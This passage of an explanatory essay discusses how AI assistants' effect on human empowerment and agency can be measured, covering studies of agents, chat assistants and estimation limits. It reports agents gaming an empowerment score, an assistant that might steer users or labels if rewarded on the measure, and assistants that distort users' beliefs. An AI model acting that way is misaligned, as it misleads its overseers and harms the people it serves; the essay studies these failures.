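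The calculation needs a record of which goal people were pursuing in each episode. A company could ask its users, but their answers would leave out goals they had given up on. Suppose an assistant blocks four of the eight goals and people stop trying for them. If they still succeed at the other four 90% of the time, the formula still gives 2.25 bits because it assumes that all eight goals are equally likely. With four equally common goals, the correct value can be at most 2 bits. So a monitor could miss a loss of options once people had adapted to it.

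Ruiz-Serra and colleagues want this floor used for monitoring, not as a reward, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. An assistant rewarded for a high floor could steer people towards easy requests or influence how episodes are labelled. Without that reward, the assistant doesn't have this reason to distort the measurement, though people may still misread it.

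### Estimating bits from behaviour

Other researchers have tried to estimate empowerment itself from records of behaviour. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) does this for AI agents that act through text. It adapts ESR's contrastive method to written observations and actions to estimate the agent's effective empowerment.

They checked the estimates in two text-based puzzles, a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could compute the true values. The rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When the researchers reworded the descriptions of each position, simple counting gave inaccurate estimates because it counted every new wording as a new state. Its typical error on the grid was 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 bits for their program.

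Outside the puzzles, they had no true values and compared the estimates with how well agents did their tasks. Four language models, all of them old by now, browsed copies of websites. Estimated empowerment closely tracked performance on three of the four sites but was unrelated to it on the fourth, a shop where agents also had to reason about prices. The exceptions are instructive:

- On a copy of Reddit, one model wandered off to outside websites in 40% of its attempts. It reached many different pages and got a high empowerment score while failing its tasks.
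- In a customer-service test where all the models failed at least 93% of the time, smaller models invented invalid commands. Each produced a different error message, so the smaller models scored higher than the larger one.

In both cases, the agents did affect what they saw next, but in ways that didn't help with the task. These are naturally occurring versions of the useless switches, and they appeared even though nobody was training the agents to raise the score.

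The estimates were more useful for picking out important moments. In one test, an agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could use a shop's administration page. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True effective empowerment can't be negative on average, and Song and colleagues attribute the negative values to their approximation. The gap was still large enough to detect that an agent had gained access to something, without anyone listing that event in advance.

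All of these results concern the empowerment of AI agents. Estimating a person's empowerment in the same way would require a similarly complete record of what the person did and saw, which seldom exists outside a chat window or a game.

More data would not always help. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method that guarantees a lower bound on mutual information with 99% confidence and without assumptions about the data. With N samples, that lower bound will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For a million samples, this limit is about 47 bits.

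That is enough for a house with four rooms. But someone who makes one free choice between two options every minute has 200 bits after 200 minutes, and certifying 200 bits would take about 10²⁹ samples. The limit matters most for a floor, because checking a floor requires showing that people have at least a certain amount. It doesn't rule out good estimates without a guarantee, and McAllester and Stratos propose a method for making them. An analyst could also assume that the minutes are independent and measure them one at a time, but the certificate would then depend on that assumption.

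### Evidence from deployed assistants

Two studies of chat assistants avoid bits altogether and look for behaviour that supports or undermines people's control.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour. For each kind, one language model wrote 500 user messages and another scored every reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults. For example, when a student asks for help understanding a problem without being told the answer, a reply that states the answer loses seven points.

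| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Going along with a user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

The researchers compared the replies with their own idea of a supportive one, and nobody measured what users could do before or after. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may prefer a quick answer based on a guess to a clarifying question. People also disagree about what counts as support. When 468 people rated 900 of the replies, the typical person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scoring model's agreement with the average of all the raters was 0.58.

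A single total would also hide low scores and sharp drops on individual measures. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at going along with unusual values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 90% on social boundaries, while its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 13%. Sturgeon and colleagues say developers should not treat the scores as targets.

*Who's in Charge?* used language models to classify 1.5 million real Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for three kinds of harm: false beliefs about reality, value judgements that aren't the user's own, and actions that don't fit the user's values. Conversations rarely show what a user's values are, so the study mainly measures the potential for harm. For example, a user who asks Claude to write every message to a partner, and sends each one unchanged, may or may not be acting against their own values.

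Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind ranged from under 1% for software development to about 8% for relationships and lifestyle. Signs of actual harm were rarer. About 0.048% of conversations showed a user adopting distorted beliefs, and 0.018% showed actions the user seemed to regret. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

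The study compares users with an ideal in which they see their situation accurately and act on their own values. It has no control group of people without an AI system, so it can't show how many would have reached the same false beliefs anyway. By design, it also doesn't measure how many options people have. If an assistant persuades a resident that the neighbours are spies, the resident counts as disempowered, even though they can still reach the same rooms and their empowerment in bits hasn't fallen. A driver who can no longer navigate by the stars doesn't count as disempowered if satellite navigation works just as well for what they want.

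In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average only when users had acted or judged against their own values, often with signs of regret. Users who had adopted distorted beliefs still gave above-average ratings. User approval is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of control in training, because people often can't tell when they have lost some control.

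### Which objective needs the better measure

Errors in the measure mislead a maximizer because the top-scoring action is often one with an inflated score. Suppose that every action open to an assistant would leave the resident with exactly 2 bits, and that each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The highest estimate then depends on how many actions the assistant considers:

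| Actions the assistant considers | Average estimate for the top-scoring action, in bits |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

For a maximizer that considers 10,000 actions, the predicted gain is thus nearly 2 bits when the actual gain is zero. This error grows with the number of actions considered, so a more capable assistant, which can consider more actions, needs a more accurate measure.

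The relative objective reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the reference level is 2 bits, the penalty is one-sided with λ at 1, and closing two rooms would earn the assistant 0.5 points on its task but lower the person's empowerment to 1 bit. With accurate estimates, the penalty would be 1 point and the assistant would leave the rooms open. But if it can find a hundred ways of closing them, the highest estimate will be about 2.3 bits. That is above the reference level, so there is no penalty and the assistant closes the rooms. It still gains less from the estimation errors than the maximizer does, because they can at most remove the 1-point penalty.

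An assistant's predictions can also affect the measure. Heitzig and Potham note that the world models behind such decisions will sometimes have to make predictions that influence what they predict. If an assistant expects the resident never to use the study and so stops heating it, the resident will stop using it. Judged by effective empowerment, the room then seems not to have mattered. This can happen whether the assistant is maximizing empowerment or holding it at a reference level.

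The relative objective is less exposed to errors, but it requires a second estimate. Yang and colleagues had to estimate the bystander's empowerment twice, once with the trained assistant and once with the reference assistant. If the two estimates have independent errors of 0.5 bits, their difference has an error of about 0.7 bits. But errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out. A measure that wrongly counts a useless lamp adds the same bit to each estimate, so the difference can be more accurate than either estimate alone.

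Yang and colleagues could run both assistants in the same simulated grid, but outside a simulation, people live through only one of the two histories. For today's assistants, a randomized trial could partly make up for this by comparing people who have an assistant with similar people who don't. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend such trials for studying the effects of the behaviours they scored. A trial would give a usable average for an inaction reference, though not a figure for any one person. It could not give even that average for a system that affects everyone, because there would be no control group.
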